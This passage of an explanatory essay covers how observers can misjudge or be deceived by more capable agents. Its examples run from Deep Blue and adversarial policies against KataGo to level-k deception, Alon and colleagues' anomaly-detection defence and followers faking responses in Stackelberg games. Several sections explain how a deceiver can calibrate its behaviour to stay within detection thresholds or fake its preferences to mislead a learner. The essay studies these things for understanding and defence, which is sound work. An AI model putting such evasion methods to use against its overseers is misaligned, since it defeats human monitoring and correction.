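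At the end of this reasoning, no type of stranger has a good reason to order quiche. If the stranger orders it anyway, Battigalli's bully assumes he is as sophisticated as the move allows, and concludes that he is a wimp who didn't think the matter through. This inference is sensible if the two are equally capable. But a stranger who is more capable than the bully may have a reason that the bully hasn't thought of, in which case the bully would mistake a clever move for a foolish one.

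### Trusting the mover's competence

An observer who can't find the reason for a move may still be able to infer something from the mover's ability. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, names this situation after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write convincingly about characters much more intelligent than himself. Anyone who could predict every move of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could play as well as it did by making the predicted moves. Its programmers played much worse, so they couldn't do this. But they knew that it would try to win and would probably succeed.

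Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. On each turn, an observer assigns probabilities to Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The observer therefore assigns the same probabilities to both machines' next moves, but should expect a much easier game against RandomBlue. A move that the observer thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the move is probably good for a reason the observer missed.

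This argument depends on how often the opponent makes each kind of surprising move. Suppose that once in 50 moves an opponent plays a brilliant move that looks bad to the observer, and once in 1,000 a genuinely bad one. A move that looks bad then has about a 95 percent chance of being brilliant. If the opponent blundered once in 50 moves instead, the chance would be only 50 percent. The observer also needs to use the right rates for the position, since a hopeless position, for example, may have no brilliant moves left to find.

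Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines the extreme case in which the observer should never assume a mistake. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to an observer if the observer can't predict in which direction its estimates will be wrong. Short-term share prices are roughly like this for most people. They are often wrong, but very few people can tell beforehand whether they are too high or too low. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if its strategy always achieves the agent's goals at least as well as any strategy the observer can think of. Both definitions apply within a particular domain, such as chess.

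If an instrumentally efficient agent chooses X when the observer thought Y was better, either X is better than it looks or Y is worse. Efficiency is relative to the observer. Arbital advises ordinary chess players to treat a modern program as efficient, but says a grandmaster with hours to think may sometimes find a better move. It doesn't consider corporations efficient, since outsiders often recognise a corporation's mistakes years before the corporation corrects them.

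### Better for what?

We can infer from a mover's competence that a puzzling move serves their aims better than it seems to, but not what those aims are. A surprising move by a strong chess opponent is bad news because the rules make winning their aim, whereas an equally baffling card from a strong bridge partner is good news because partners win or lose together.

Suppose a company with an excellent record in property offers to sell its headquarters for half the market price. If the buyer knows that the company wants to make as much money as possible, the buyer should suspect that the building has a hidden defect or that prices are about to fall. But the company might instead want the buyer to spend its cash on an office and have none left for a takeover battle, in which case the purchase could be a mistake even if the building is a bargain. The more capable the company, the more confident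 the buyer can be that the offer serves some purpose, but the company's capability doesn't help the buyer work out which one.

Battigalli's receiver has the same problem. The receiver could explain why the sender continued only because it knew what each outcome was worth to the sender. If the receiver allows for any aims, some will always make the move rational, so assuming the move is rational doesn't narrow down the sender's aims.

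An observer may still recognise a step that would be useful for many different aims. Arbital gives the example of an alien machine with superconducting cables. Engineers could work out that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, a government that sees a rival buying up fuel can infer that the rival expects to need it, but not whether the rival fears a blockade or plans an invasion.

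### Kasparov and the bug

Few real players are efficient, and an observer who overestimates a strong opponent can lose as a result. Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a six-game match against Deep Blue in May 1997. He was winning the first game when the machine passed up a check that would have prolonged it and made a rook move that lost immediately. In Foo's radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2014), Murray Campbell, one of the machine's engineers, says that a bug had made it play a random move. His colleague Feng-hsiung Hsu gives a similar account in his book *Behind Deep Blue*. A smaller version of the machine had lost a pawn in a training match because of the same bug, which the team fixed the night after the first game.

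The statistician Nate Silver made the move famous in his book *The Signal and the Noise*. He argued that Kasparov, unable to believe the machine had blundered, took the move as a sign of superior intelligence and lost confidence. Boyd's *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?* retells the story and adds that Kasparov spent the evening analysing the move with his own chess computer.

There is good evidence for the bug but only weak evidence that it affected the rest of the match. Foo asked Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard, who put the question to Kasparov and reported that he called the idea ridiculous. Campbell presented it only as a theory. In *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, Hyatt calls the idea idle speculation. He is a chess programmer who read Hsu's book in manuscript and had at first doubted that there was a bug. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a report on the match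 by the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat, doesn't mention the move and describes Kasparov as exuberant after the game. Friedel, who was on Kasparov's team during the match, tells readers of *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (2014) to judge for themselves whether the move was "so bad that Kasparov thought it was good".

There is better evidence that Kasparov made a similar mistake in the second game. He set a trap that computers usually fell for, offering material in return for a chance to counter-attack. Deep Blue declined the material and played a quiet bishop move. Kasparov thought only the best human players could find that move, and he later suggested that humans might have helped the machine. Hyatt points to a more ordinary explanation in the machine's log, which shows that Deep Blue had preferred to go for the material until a deeper search showed that the bishop move was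 better. Albert Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, found that the leading chess programs of the time also declined the material, though they identified more than one way to win. Some accounts, including one in TIME, confuse this strong move with the random one from the first game.

Later in the same game, Deep Blue made a real mistake that would have let Kasparov force a draw, but he didn't see it and resigned. According to Greengard, Kasparov would have looked for such a mistake by a human but assumed that the computer would never allow one. But the drawing line was a little too long for the machine to calculate. If the other results had stayed the same, a draw would have let Kasparov tie the match 3–3 instead of losing it by one point.

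Deep Blue was better than Kasparov had expected within the range of its search, and unreliable beyond it. Kasparov inferred from one brilliant move that it would also be reliable elsewhere. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* raises a related objection to arguments based on efficiency: many of the important cases involve systems that are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others.

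### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go programs far stronger than any human have still had systematic weaknesses. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but could be beaten by ordinary amateurs.

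In Go, players surround each other's stones to capture them. The attacking program lets KataGo form a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds that ring from outside. KataGo seems not to detect the danger until it is too late, and loses the whole ring. Humans can learn the trick as well. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, used it without computer help during the games and won 14 of 15 against a bot that used KataGo.

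A spectator who trusts KataGo's judgement would misread such a game. When KataGo leaves the ring undefended, the spectator would conclude, by the argument from competence, that the ring is safer than it looks. They would do better to trust what they can see on the board. They would also misjudge the attacker, whose moves look weak and mostly are, but lead KataGo into the kind of position it evaluates wrongly.

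A program's average blunder rate is therefore a poor guide to how it will play when an opponent can choose the position. KataGo may blunder in almost every game against this opponent even if it hardly ever does against ordinary players. For the same reason, a less capable player who finds a weakness in a more capable one doesn't have to be good at anything else to exploit it.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to correct the weakness. They examined a version of KataGo that had trained on hand-made examples of the trick, put another through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and built a program with a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences worked against known attacks, but new attackers trained against each program beat all three. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

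### An offer that mentions something new

A move may also be hard to understand because it depends on a fact that the observer has never considered. Arbital compares this to showing the design of a modern air conditioner to someone from the eleventh century, who wouldn't recognise it as a way to cool a room even after studying it. Economists study a milder version, called unawareness, in which one side could easily understand the missing fact if someone mentioned it. A person who is unaware of an event has never thought about it, so they have no prior to update when someone else brings it up. This differs from giving the event a probability of zero, which means having considered it and ruled it out.

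In Erkut Ozbay's *Unawareness and Strategic Announcements in Games with Uncertainty* (2007), an informed player can mention an event to a decision maker who was unaware of it. The decision maker must then form a belief about how likely the event is. The paper uses forward induction to restrict that belief, so the decision maker should consider only beliefs that would explain why the informed player chose to mention the event.

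Suppose a homeowner wants fire insurance and has never thought about landslides. The insurer offers to cover them as well for an extra \$300 a year. A landslide would cost the homeowner \$200,000. If the annual probability of one is $q$, the insurer expects to gain

$$300-200{,}000\,q$$

from the extra cover. This is positive only if $q$ is below 0.15 percent, or about one landslide in 670 years. If the insurer knows the risk and only wants to make a profit on the cover, the homeowner can infer that landslides are rarer than that.

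The insurer's offer doesn't show that landslides are common enough to worry about. For a homeowner who dislikes risk enough to pay up to one and a half times the expected loss, the cover is worth \$300 only if $q$ is at least 0.1 percent. But the insurer would make the same offer if landslides were much rarer, and would profit most if they never happened.

An insurer who can predict the homeowner's reaction may take advantage of it. Suppose the mere mention of landslides frightens the homeowner into thinking that they have a 1 percent chance of happening each year, so that the cover seems worth \$3,000. At that price, the insurer profits whenever $q$ is below 1.5 percent, so the homeowner's estimate is consistent with the offer. If the true figure is 0.1 percent, the homeowner pays \$3,000 for cover that costs the insurer \$200 on average. Ozbay's test rules out beliefs that would make the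 offer irrational, but the insurer can choose a price that is consistent with the homeowner's exaggerated fear.

The inference is different if the insurer mentions landslides in order to exclude them. Suppose the policy covers every kind of damage it doesn't specifically exclude, and earns the insurer \$100 a year before any landslide claims. Excluding landslides would scare off a fifth of customers and cut this to \$80 on average. The insurer gains from the exclusion only if landslides would cost it more than \$20 a year, which means $q$ must be above 0.01 percent. By working out what the insurer would have lost by not mentioning landslides, the homeowner can infer an upper limit on the danger from an offer to cover them and a lower limit from a refusal.

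Emel Filiz-Ozbay's *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory* (2012) studies an insurer that knows about more dangers than its customer does. In some equilibria, the insurer deliberately leaves some of these dangers out of the contract, and the customer doesn't notice. Competition between equally well-informed insurers makes customers more aware, because a rival can win business by pointing out what a policy leaves out.

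Competition can also make the price more informative. If several insurers know that landslides have a 0.1 percent annual probability, they will tend to undercut each other until the extra cover costs little more than \$200. The homeowner can then infer the approximate risk from the price. This inference fails if the insurers collude, or if only one of them knows about the danger.

### What silence reveals

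An observer who knows which questions to ask can learn a lot from silence. Battigalli considers a seller who can prove that a product's quality is at least some level but can't overstate it. The seller of the best product will prove that it is the best. A seller who proves only that a product is at least second best must therefore be selling the second best, and the same reasoning continues down to the worst. The buyer only has to consider that the quality may be no better than the seller has proved. A homeowner who has never thought of landslides can't draw this kind of inference from silence about them.

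But people do know that they may have overlooked something. Jean Tirole's *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (2009) models a buyer who orders a standard design, knowing it may prove unsuitable for a reason neither side has yet identified. A seller who discovers the problem before signing may say nothing and later charge a high price for the necessary changes. The buyer can reduce this risk by spending time and money to look for problems first.

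Suppose the design has a 20 percent chance of being unsuitable, and the seller would notice half of all problems. Silence would lower the probability to 11 percent if the seller always reported the problems it noticed, but would leave it at 20 percent if the seller never did. A buyer who wrongly assumes that the seller is frank will therefore check too little. Tirole finds that buyers can also check too much, because part of their gain from checking is money that would otherwise have gone to the seller, which doesn't make the two better off overall.

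## How does a deeper reasoner mislead a shallower one, and can the victim notice?

A buyer who wrongly assumes that a seller is frank has misjudged how the seller thinks, and a seller who foresees this mistake can exploit it. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the defeated general Cao Cao can escape by an easy main road or by the difficult Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there, counting on Cao Cao not to believe this honest signal. Cao Cao has read that a general should make a show of force where he is weak, so he takes the fires for a bluff, chooses the Huarong Road and walks into the ambush.

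### Levels of reasoning

Economists analyse such contests with level-k models. Crawford (2019) explains in *Deceived while Rational?* that these models start from a naive player at level 0. In games with messages, a level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes it. Every player above level 0 assumes the opponent is exactly one level lower and correctly works out the best response, so a level-1 player responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. Crawford places Cao Cao at level 2 and Kongming at level 3.

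Crawford also describes a betting experiment by Brocas and colleagues in which the levels are easy to tell apart. The state is A, B or C, each equally likely. Player 1 learns only whether the state is C, and player 2 learns only whether it is A. If both bet, they receive the amounts below. If either refuses, each gets 10.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 30 | 5 |

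Suppose player 1 learns that the state is A or B. At level 1, they expect an average of 15 and bet. At level 2, player 1 notices that player 2 would refuse in A, so a bet could go ahead only in B, where it would pay 5. Player 1 therefore refuses unless the state is C. A level-3 player 2 foresees this and refuses too, since C would bring only 5. Fully rational players would never bet with each other, but half of the participants bet. The researchers found groups whose choices matched levels 1, 2 and 3, and one group whose choices matched none.

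### Lying about an attack

Before D-Day, the Allies stationed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would land at Calais, and then landed in Normandy. It is odd that the Germans trusted a sign their enemy could so easily fake. If the Allies expected the trick to work, it is also odd that they didn't pretend to prepare for Normandy and then attack Calais, where an unopposed landing would have been worth more.

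Crawford (2001) addressed both puzzles in a talk called *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, and Crawford (2003) published the model under the same title. The attacker announces a target, which may be a lie, and then both sides choose where to send their forces. With one of Crawford's values for the advantage of Calais, the attacker gains and the defender loses:

| | Defender guards Normandy | Defender guards Calais |
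|---|---|---|
| Attack on Calais | 1.4 | 0 |
| Attack on Normandy | 0 | 1 |

If both sides are fully rational and know this about each other, the defender ignores the announcement and neither side deceives the other. The attacker chooses Calais 42 percent of the time, the defender guards Normandy 42 percent of the time, and the attacker gains 0.58 on average.

Crawford then added players who reason to a fixed level. Among attackers, liars announce Normandy and truth-tellers announce Calais, but both attack Calais, the bigger prize. Liars expect the defender to believe the announcement, while truth-tellers expect the defender to disbelieve it. Among defenders, believers guard the announced target and inverters guard the other one. Both sides also include sophisticated players, who know how common each kind of player is but can't tell which kind they are facing.

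Suppose 60 percent of attackers are liars, 20 percent are truth-tellers and 20 percent are sophisticated, while 45 percent of defenders are believers, 15 percent are inverters and 40 percent are sophisticated. A sophisticated attacker does best to announce Calais and attack Normandy, as the Allies did. This beats believers and sophisticated defenders, for an average gain of 0.85. Announcing Normandy and attacking Calais would beat only believers, for an average gain of 0.63.

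The sophisticated defenders guard Calais even though they understand the trick. When they hear "Calais", the attacker is equally likely to be a truth-teller who will attack Calais or a sophisticated player who will attack Normandy. They have an even chance of losing 1 if they guard Calais, and of losing 1.4 if they guard Normandy. When they hear "Normandy", they know that the attacker is a liar, so they guard Calais again. Their inference is correct on average across the population of attackers, and they lose only 0.20 per encounter, compared with 1.04 for believers, but they lose every time they meet a sophisticated attacker.

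If believers are common enough, a sophisticated attacker instead announces Normandy and attacks Calais, the more valuable target. With three believers for every inverter, this happens once believers make up more than about 58 percent of defenders.

The result is very different when most players are sophisticated. Suppose they make up 60 percent of each side. The other attackers are liars (30 percent) and truth-tellers (10 percent), and the other defenders are believers (30 percent) and inverters (10 percent). If sophisticated attackers always announced Calais and attacked Normandy, sophisticated defenders would expect the attack at Normandy, because few of the attackers announcing Calais would be truth-tellers. Sophisticated players on both sides therefore choose partly at random, in proportions that offset the habits of the other players on their own side. After either announcement, 42 percent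 of attackers go to Calais and 42 percent of defenders guard Normandy, just as if everyone were fully rational. Every defender, including the believers, then loses 0.58 on average, and every attacker, including the liars, gains 0.58.

Crawford suggests that sophisticated players would become more common until they no longer did better than the others, so that both kinds could survive. But believers are safe only because attackers can't identify them. An adversary who recognised a believer would announce Normandy, attack Calais and gain 1.4 every time.

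### Credibility built up and spent

An adversary who sends many messages can be honest for a while and still deceive later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. In Crawford's summary of the model, a friendly adviser always tells the truth. An enemy also tells the truth until a lie would be valuable enough, then lies and gives up its reputation.

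Suppose a receiver thinks that an adviser is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy, and that an enemy would lie in 10 percent of its reports on small matters. After 20 accurate reports, the receiver puts the probability of a friend at 89 percent. But if an enemy would save its lies for something important, it would have made the same 20 reports, so the probability should still be 50 percent. An enemy that knows the receiver's assumptions can work out how many accurate reports it must make before the receiver trusts it with a large decision.

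The receiver may still benefit overall from an enemy's advice. If the receiver gains 1 from each accurate report and loses 15 from the eventual lie, the advice was worth having as long as more than 15 accurate reports came first. Sobel uses this kind of reasoning to explain why people can work together for a long time without binding contracts. However, the enemy chooses when to lie, and may be able to wait for an occasion when the receiver will lose 50.

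### Receivers who trust too much

Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, tested cheap-talk theory in the laboratory. As the theory predicts, senders conveyed less information when their interests differed more from the receivers'. But the senders' messages were more informative than even the most informative equilibrium predicts, and receivers relied on them more than they would in equilibrium. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar behaviour among participants in Taiwan.

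Crawford's lecture describes a related experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent the receiver a message naming a number, which could be false. The receiver then chose a number, trying to match the true one, while the sender wanted the choice to be 0, 1 or 2 higher than the true number. When the sender wanted it 2 higher, the theory predicts that messages will be worthless and that receivers will always choose 3. Senders did exaggerate, but they still tended to name higher numbers when the truth was higher. Receivers followed the messages too closely, given how senders behaved, and chose numbers that were too high.

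Level-k reasoning can explain this pattern. Suppose the true number is 2 and the bias is 1. A sender who expects the receiver to believe the message says 3. A receiver who expects this subtracts 1. A sender who foresees the subtraction says 4, and a receiver who foresees that subtracts 2. Whichever player reasons one step further than the other gets the choice it wants. Until the messages reach the top of the scale, they depend on the true number, so a receiver who knew how many steps the sender had taken could work out the true number from the message.

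In equilibrium, exaggeration shouldn't change what receivers choose on average. *A Laboratory Test of the No-Policy-Bias Implication of the Crawford-Sobel Game* re-examined Cai and Wang's data and found that it did in every version of their experiment. Yet Cai and Wang report that both sides earned about as much as in the most informative equilibrium. Receivers may have lost by believing exaggerated messages but gained because senders revealed so much. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* describes a similar pattern across 25 years of experiments, in which senders naively add something to the truth, so receivers can infer more than they could in equilibrium. A more capable sender wouldn't reveal so much, so these receivers' earnings don't show that such trust would be safe against one.

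### Why a shallow reasoner cannot model a deeper one

*AVCORP (2026)*, a paper on detecting deception, cites evidence that people mostly reason one or two levels deep. It argues that a good detector must work out what a speaker believes and also what the speaker wants the listener to believe, and why. Some players can't work out what a speaker wants them to believe, or why, because they can't represent an opponent who reasons about them in enough depth.

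*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies this limitation in models where players reason recursively about an opponent. A depth-0 player assumes that the opponent doesn't model anyone. A depth-1 player models a depth-0 opponent and can predict how that opponent's beliefs will change after each move.

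To model the depth-1 player correctly, the depth-0 player would have to include the depth-1 player's model of the depth-0 player. That model would contain the depth-0 player's own reasoning, including its model of the depth-1 player, and so on without end. The layered models avoid this regress by letting each player represent only shallower opponents. A deeper opponent is therefore missing from the player's list of possible types. However much evidence the player collects, Bayes' rule can only shift probability among the wrong types.

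This limitation doesn't apply to a player that solves for both sides' strategies at once, as Crawford's sophisticated players do, but that requires knowing enough about the game and the other players. Crawford's evidence suggests that people facing an unfamiliar game usually reason step by step instead. An extra layer of reasoning doesn't always help, either. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work in which reasoning beyond the second level brought no additional benefit.

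### A generous first offer

Alon and colleagues simulated deception in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender has 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in multiples of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything.

The depth-0 receiver believes there are three kinds of sender. One makes offers at random. The other two are selfish and want to keep as much as possible. One of them gains from a deal only if it keeps more than 0.1, and the other only if it keeps more than 0.5. Both start with offers close to zero and raise them when the receiver refuses, so the receiver should refuse their low offers to get higher ones. But it should accept any offer from a random sender, because refusing won't affect the next offer.

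A depth-1 sender can simulate this receiver's reasoning. It also wants to keep as much as possible, but it opens with a fairly high offer. Suppose each selfish type would open with 0.5 one time in 200, and a random sender would do so one time in 11. If the receiver starts by thinking the three types equally likely, an opening offer of 0.5 raises its estimate of the probability that the sender is random from 33 percent to 90 percent. The depth-1 sender then cuts its offers sharply. Because a random sender is as likely to make low offers as high ones, the receiver can still explain the low offers as bad luck, and it keeps accepting.

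In all 12 rounds of the simulations, the receiver thought the sender was most likely choosing at random. On average, the deceptive senders kept 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expected. The senders who wanted more than half the money gained the most from the deception. Like Sobel's enemy, the senders gave up a little at the start to create a false belief, but the receiver here never considers that a sender might be deceptive.

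### Noticing without understanding

A guard ant may mistake a parasite for another ant, but it could still notice that the parasite eats and never works. Alon and colleagues give their receiver a similar defence. The receiver checks whether the sender's behaviour fits any type it knows, without trying to work out what the sender is doing.

The first check asks whether the sender's moves are typical. If a type chooses independently each round, the receiver can compare how often the sender has made each move $a$ with the frequency $F_\theta(a)$ expected from type $\theta$. The behaviour passes if the observed frequency $\hat F(a)$ satisfies

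$$|\hat F(a)-F_\theta(a)|\le \delta\,F_\theta(a)$$

where $\delta$ sets the tolerance. Frequencies vary a lot in short games, so the tolerance can depend on the number of rounds.

This comparison doesn't work for a selfish sender, whose next offer depends on earlier refusals. The receiver instead simulates many sequences of offers from each type and compresses each one with gzip. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones. If the real sequence shrinks much more or much less than most of a type's simulated sequences, the receiver rules that type out. For example, a long run of offers of 0.1 is too repetitive to have come from a random sender.

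The second check compares the receiver's total reward so far with the totals it would expect from each type of sender. A receiver who accepts everything from a random sender gets 6 units on average over 12 rounds, and in about 80 percent of games it gets between 4.6 and 7.4. A deceiver who offers 0.6 once and then 0.1 every round gives the receiver only 1.7, so it fails the check if the receiver tolerates only totals within that 80 percent range.

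The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either check in any round. If no types are left, it concludes that it is facing an opponent it can't model, and stops basing its moves on its beliefs. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it switches to minimax play, choosing the move whose worst possible result is best. In the ultimatum game, it refuses every offer for the rest of the game, even though this leaves both players with nothing.

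The threat of permanent refusal works because the deeper sender can predict it. In the simulations, the deceptive senders still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers and give the receiver more to avoid setting off the alarm. The ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40 percent. In most cases, the receiver still misidentified the sender for much of the game, but lost less by doing so.

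### The cost of suspicion

A deceiver who knows the checks can calculate how much it can take without failing them. In the example above, it could pay 4.7 in total, instead of the 6 that a random sender would pay on average, as long as it varied its offers and stayed within the limits in every round. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that their defence encourages the deceiver to learn this trick. The defence still protects the receiver because the trick leaves the deceiver less to take.

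Strict checks also reject some honest senders. If the receiver accepts only totals within the middle 80 percent, a fifth of random senders will fail on the final total alone. More will fail in earlier rounds or on the test for typical moves. The receiver then refuses money from someone who wasn't deceiving it, and refusing can't improve a random sender's offers.

Even against a real deceiver, the alarm can reduce the receiver's reward more than the deception does. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings. Against the less demanding deceiver, some hardly reduced the reward, but others cut it by more than half compared with having no defence. The more demanding deceiver gains only by keeping more than half of the money. It took part only when the checks were lenient, because under stricter ones it couldn't make offers that were both profitable for itself and acceptable to the receiver.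 The best settings depended on the sender.

The reward ratio can therefore fall without the receiver gaining anything, because a receiver can make the outcome more equal by destroying money that both sides would otherwise have shared. In the simulations, the receiver also had accurate models of the ordinary senders. A receiver with poor models would see anomalies even when nobody was deceiving it. Alon and colleagues suggest that such an oversensitive alarm could make a person seem paranoid even if they had no elaborate theory about other people's motives.

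Unexpected generosity can also set off the alarm, because the reward check has an upper limit too. A receiver could remove that limit and accept the extra money, but Alon and colleagues point out that a deceiver may be generous until it betrays the receiver, like the witch who feeds Hansel and Gretel.

### When the better-informed player is the victim

Alon and colleagues also tested their defence in a game where the players' interests are exactly opposed. The game uses the same matrices as the hint game from Aumann and Maschler's theory and lasts 12 rounds, with the payments hidden until the end. The observer doesn't know whether the other player knows which matrix they are playing.

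A naive informed player plays top in $a$ and bottom in $b$, because those rows give the highest average reward if the columns are equally likely. A depth-0 observer expects this and soon works out the matrix. A depth-1 informed player exploits that expectation by opening with the opposite row. In $a$, it plays bottom, so the observer concludes that the matrix is $b$, chooses the left column and loses 4 points. In the simulations, the difference between the two players' rewards averaged 7 points a round, out of a possible 8. The informed player therefore gained about 3.5 points a round, compared with the 1 point a round it could expect in the long run against an equally capable observer.

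When the depth-1 player plays bottom in $a$ to mislead its opponent, a depth-2 observer recognises the deception and chooses the right column, which earns the observer 2. The depth-1 player can't model an opponent who sees through the deception, so it attributes the unexpected choice to chance and carries on. It loses even though it knows the matrix and its opponent doesn't, because its opponent reasons more deeply.

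With the defence in place, the depth-1 player notices that the observer's choices are unlike those of a depth-0 observer. The payments are hidden, so it can't use the reward check and relies on the test for typical moves. Once the alarm goes off, it chooses the row with the better worst result. In $a$, that is the top row, which can't pay less than 0, while the bottom row could cost it 2. A naive, truthful player would make the same choice. The observer can now infer the matrix, but the most it can do with this knowledge is hold the payment to zero.

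Breaking even is better than losing 2 a round, but the informed player can guarantee more. The partly revealing strategy for the hint game would earn it at least 1 a round on average across the two matrices, however deeply the observer reasons. The alarm makes the player defend itself separately in each matrix, so the player gives up the benefit of the observer not knowing which matrix they are playing.

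### Learning a new reply

A player who notices an unfamiliar opponent could try to learn how to beat it instead of retreating to a fixed defence. Yang and colleagues built a program for competitive games that does this. It tracks its recent win rate, and if that falls below a threshold, it infers that the opponent is using a strategy it hasn't encountered before. A longer record of results makes this inference more accurate but slower, and the program keeps losing in the meantime.

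Once the alarm goes off, the program experiments to find the best reply to the new strategy. Yang and colleagues assume that the opponent will not change strategy during this period, because otherwise the program may never settle on an answer. An opponent that can model the program has good reason to change strategy then, or to let the program succeed for a while against a strategy the opponent is about to abandon.

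## Can a player learn a more capable opponent's aims by watching its choices?

Learning from an opponent is harder still if the opponent chooses its moves because of what they will reveal. Economists routinely infer what people want from their choices. If a shopper buys a jacket at \$60 but refuses it at \$80, it is probably worth between \$60 and \$80 to them. This assumes that the shopper thinks only about the current purchase. A shopper who knows that the shop uses past sales to set next month's prices has a reason to refuse at \$60 too.

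### Inferring values from bids

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a careful version of this inference, which Nekipelov and colleagues developed for online advertising auctions. The method assumes only that advertisers have low regret, not that they bid perfectly. Low regret means that no single fixed bid would have earned them much more over the whole period.

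Suppose an advertiser's bids won an average of 0.4 clicks per auction and cost 20 cents per auction. A higher fixed bid would have won 0.6 clicks for 36 cents, and a lower one 0.2 clicks for 8 cents. If the advertiser has no regret, the extra 0.2 clicks can't have been worth more than the extra 16 cents, so a click is worth at most 80 cents. By the same reasoning about the lower bid, a click is worth at least 60 cents. If the analyst allows for a regret of 1 cent per auction, the range widens to between 55 and 85 cents. In general, each alternative bid $z$ limits the possible values $v$ through

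$$v\,\Delta x(z)-\Delta p(z)\ge -r$$

where $\Delta x(z)$ and $\Delta p(z)$ are the extra clicks and extra payments from the actual bids compared with always bidding $z$, and $r$ is the regret.

Inferring how much an advertiser values clicks from its bids works if the advertiser wants to make money in these auctions. An advertiser who bids low to persuade the platform to cut its minimum price can make exactly the same bids as one who values clicks less.

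### A worker who refuses hard shifts

Theorists study this problem in leader-follower games, also called Stackelberg games. The leader commits to a strategy, which can be a set of probabilities over moves, and the follower sees the commitment and responds. A leader can calculate the best commitment if it knows the follower's payoffs, and otherwise it can try different commitments and learn the payoffs from the responses. *Strategic Inference in Stackelberg Games* (2025) has the leader choose moves that make the follower's aims easier to infer, but leaves for later work the case where the follower deliberately distorts its responses. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* that earlier methods assumed the follower responds truthfully.

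Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, give an example whose numbers fit an employer and a worker. The employer announces what share of shifts will be hard, and the worker takes the job or stays at home. The employer's payoff comes first:

| | Worker takes the job | Worker stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Hard shift | 1, 0 | 0, 0.1 |
| Easy shift | 0, 1 | 0, 0.1 |

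An honest worker takes the job as long as no more than 90 percent of shifts are hard. The employer learns this limit by trial and makes exactly 90 percent of shifts hard. On average, the employer then gets 0.9 and the worker gets 0.1.

The worker can do much better by acting as if staying at home were worth 1, which means refusing any schedule that includes hard shifts. The employer concludes that the worker won't accept hard shifts, so it may as well offer only easy ones. The employer then gets 0 and the worker gets 1.

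The employer gets 0 whatever it does, so it has no positive reason to offer easy shifts. The worker can give it a reason by accepting schedules in which up to 1 percent of shifts are hard. The employer's best schedule then has exactly 1 percent hard shifts, which gives the employer 0.01 and the worker 0.99.

More trials won't help the employer, because a worker who really valued staying at home at 0.99 would respond the same way every time. Tests for unusual behaviour won't help either, because the worker is behaving as someone with different preferences typically would.

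### What a follower can get by faking

Birmpas and colleagues prove that in any finite leader-follower game, a follower free to fake its responses can induce exactly those outcomes that give the leader at least its maximin value, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. The employer's maximin value is 0, because the worker can always stay at home.

To see why, suppose the follower picks such an outcome, consisting of a commitment by the leader and a response to it. The follower gives that response to that commitment, and responds to every other commitment in whichever way is worst for the leader. The other commitments then earn the leader only their worst-case payoffs. By definition, none of these is higher than the maximin value, so the leader can't do better than the outcome the follower picked. If that outcome gave the leader less than the maximin value, the deception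 would fail, because the leader could switch to the commitment that guarantees it more.

The follower can therefore search all the outcomes above this limit for the one it likes best. That outcome may still be good for the leader if the two sides' interests overlap, but learning doesn't guarantee the leader more than it could have guaranteed itself without learning.

### Fake responses that make sense

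The responses in this proof may look suspicious. If a follower's payoffs are fixed, a response that is best against two different commitments must also be best against any mixture of them. A worker who took the job when 20 or 60 percent of shifts were hard, but refused it at 40 percent, couldn't be acting on fixed payoffs like those in the table, and a leader who noticed this would know the follower was faking.

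Birmpas and colleagues show that a follower can avoid this mistake and still induce any outcome that arbitrary fake responses can. For each such outcome, a computer can quickly find an invented table of payoffs that produces it. These payoffs describe a follower that mostly wants the leader to do badly. The exception is the response in the chosen outcome, which the follower is happy to give as long as the leader gains no more from it than the follower intended.

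The leader might be indifferent between several commitments, as the employer was. Unless the leader's own payoffs contain certain ties, the follower can invent payoffs that give the leader a single best choice, and can keep its own loss from doing so as small as it likes.

### Imitating a known type

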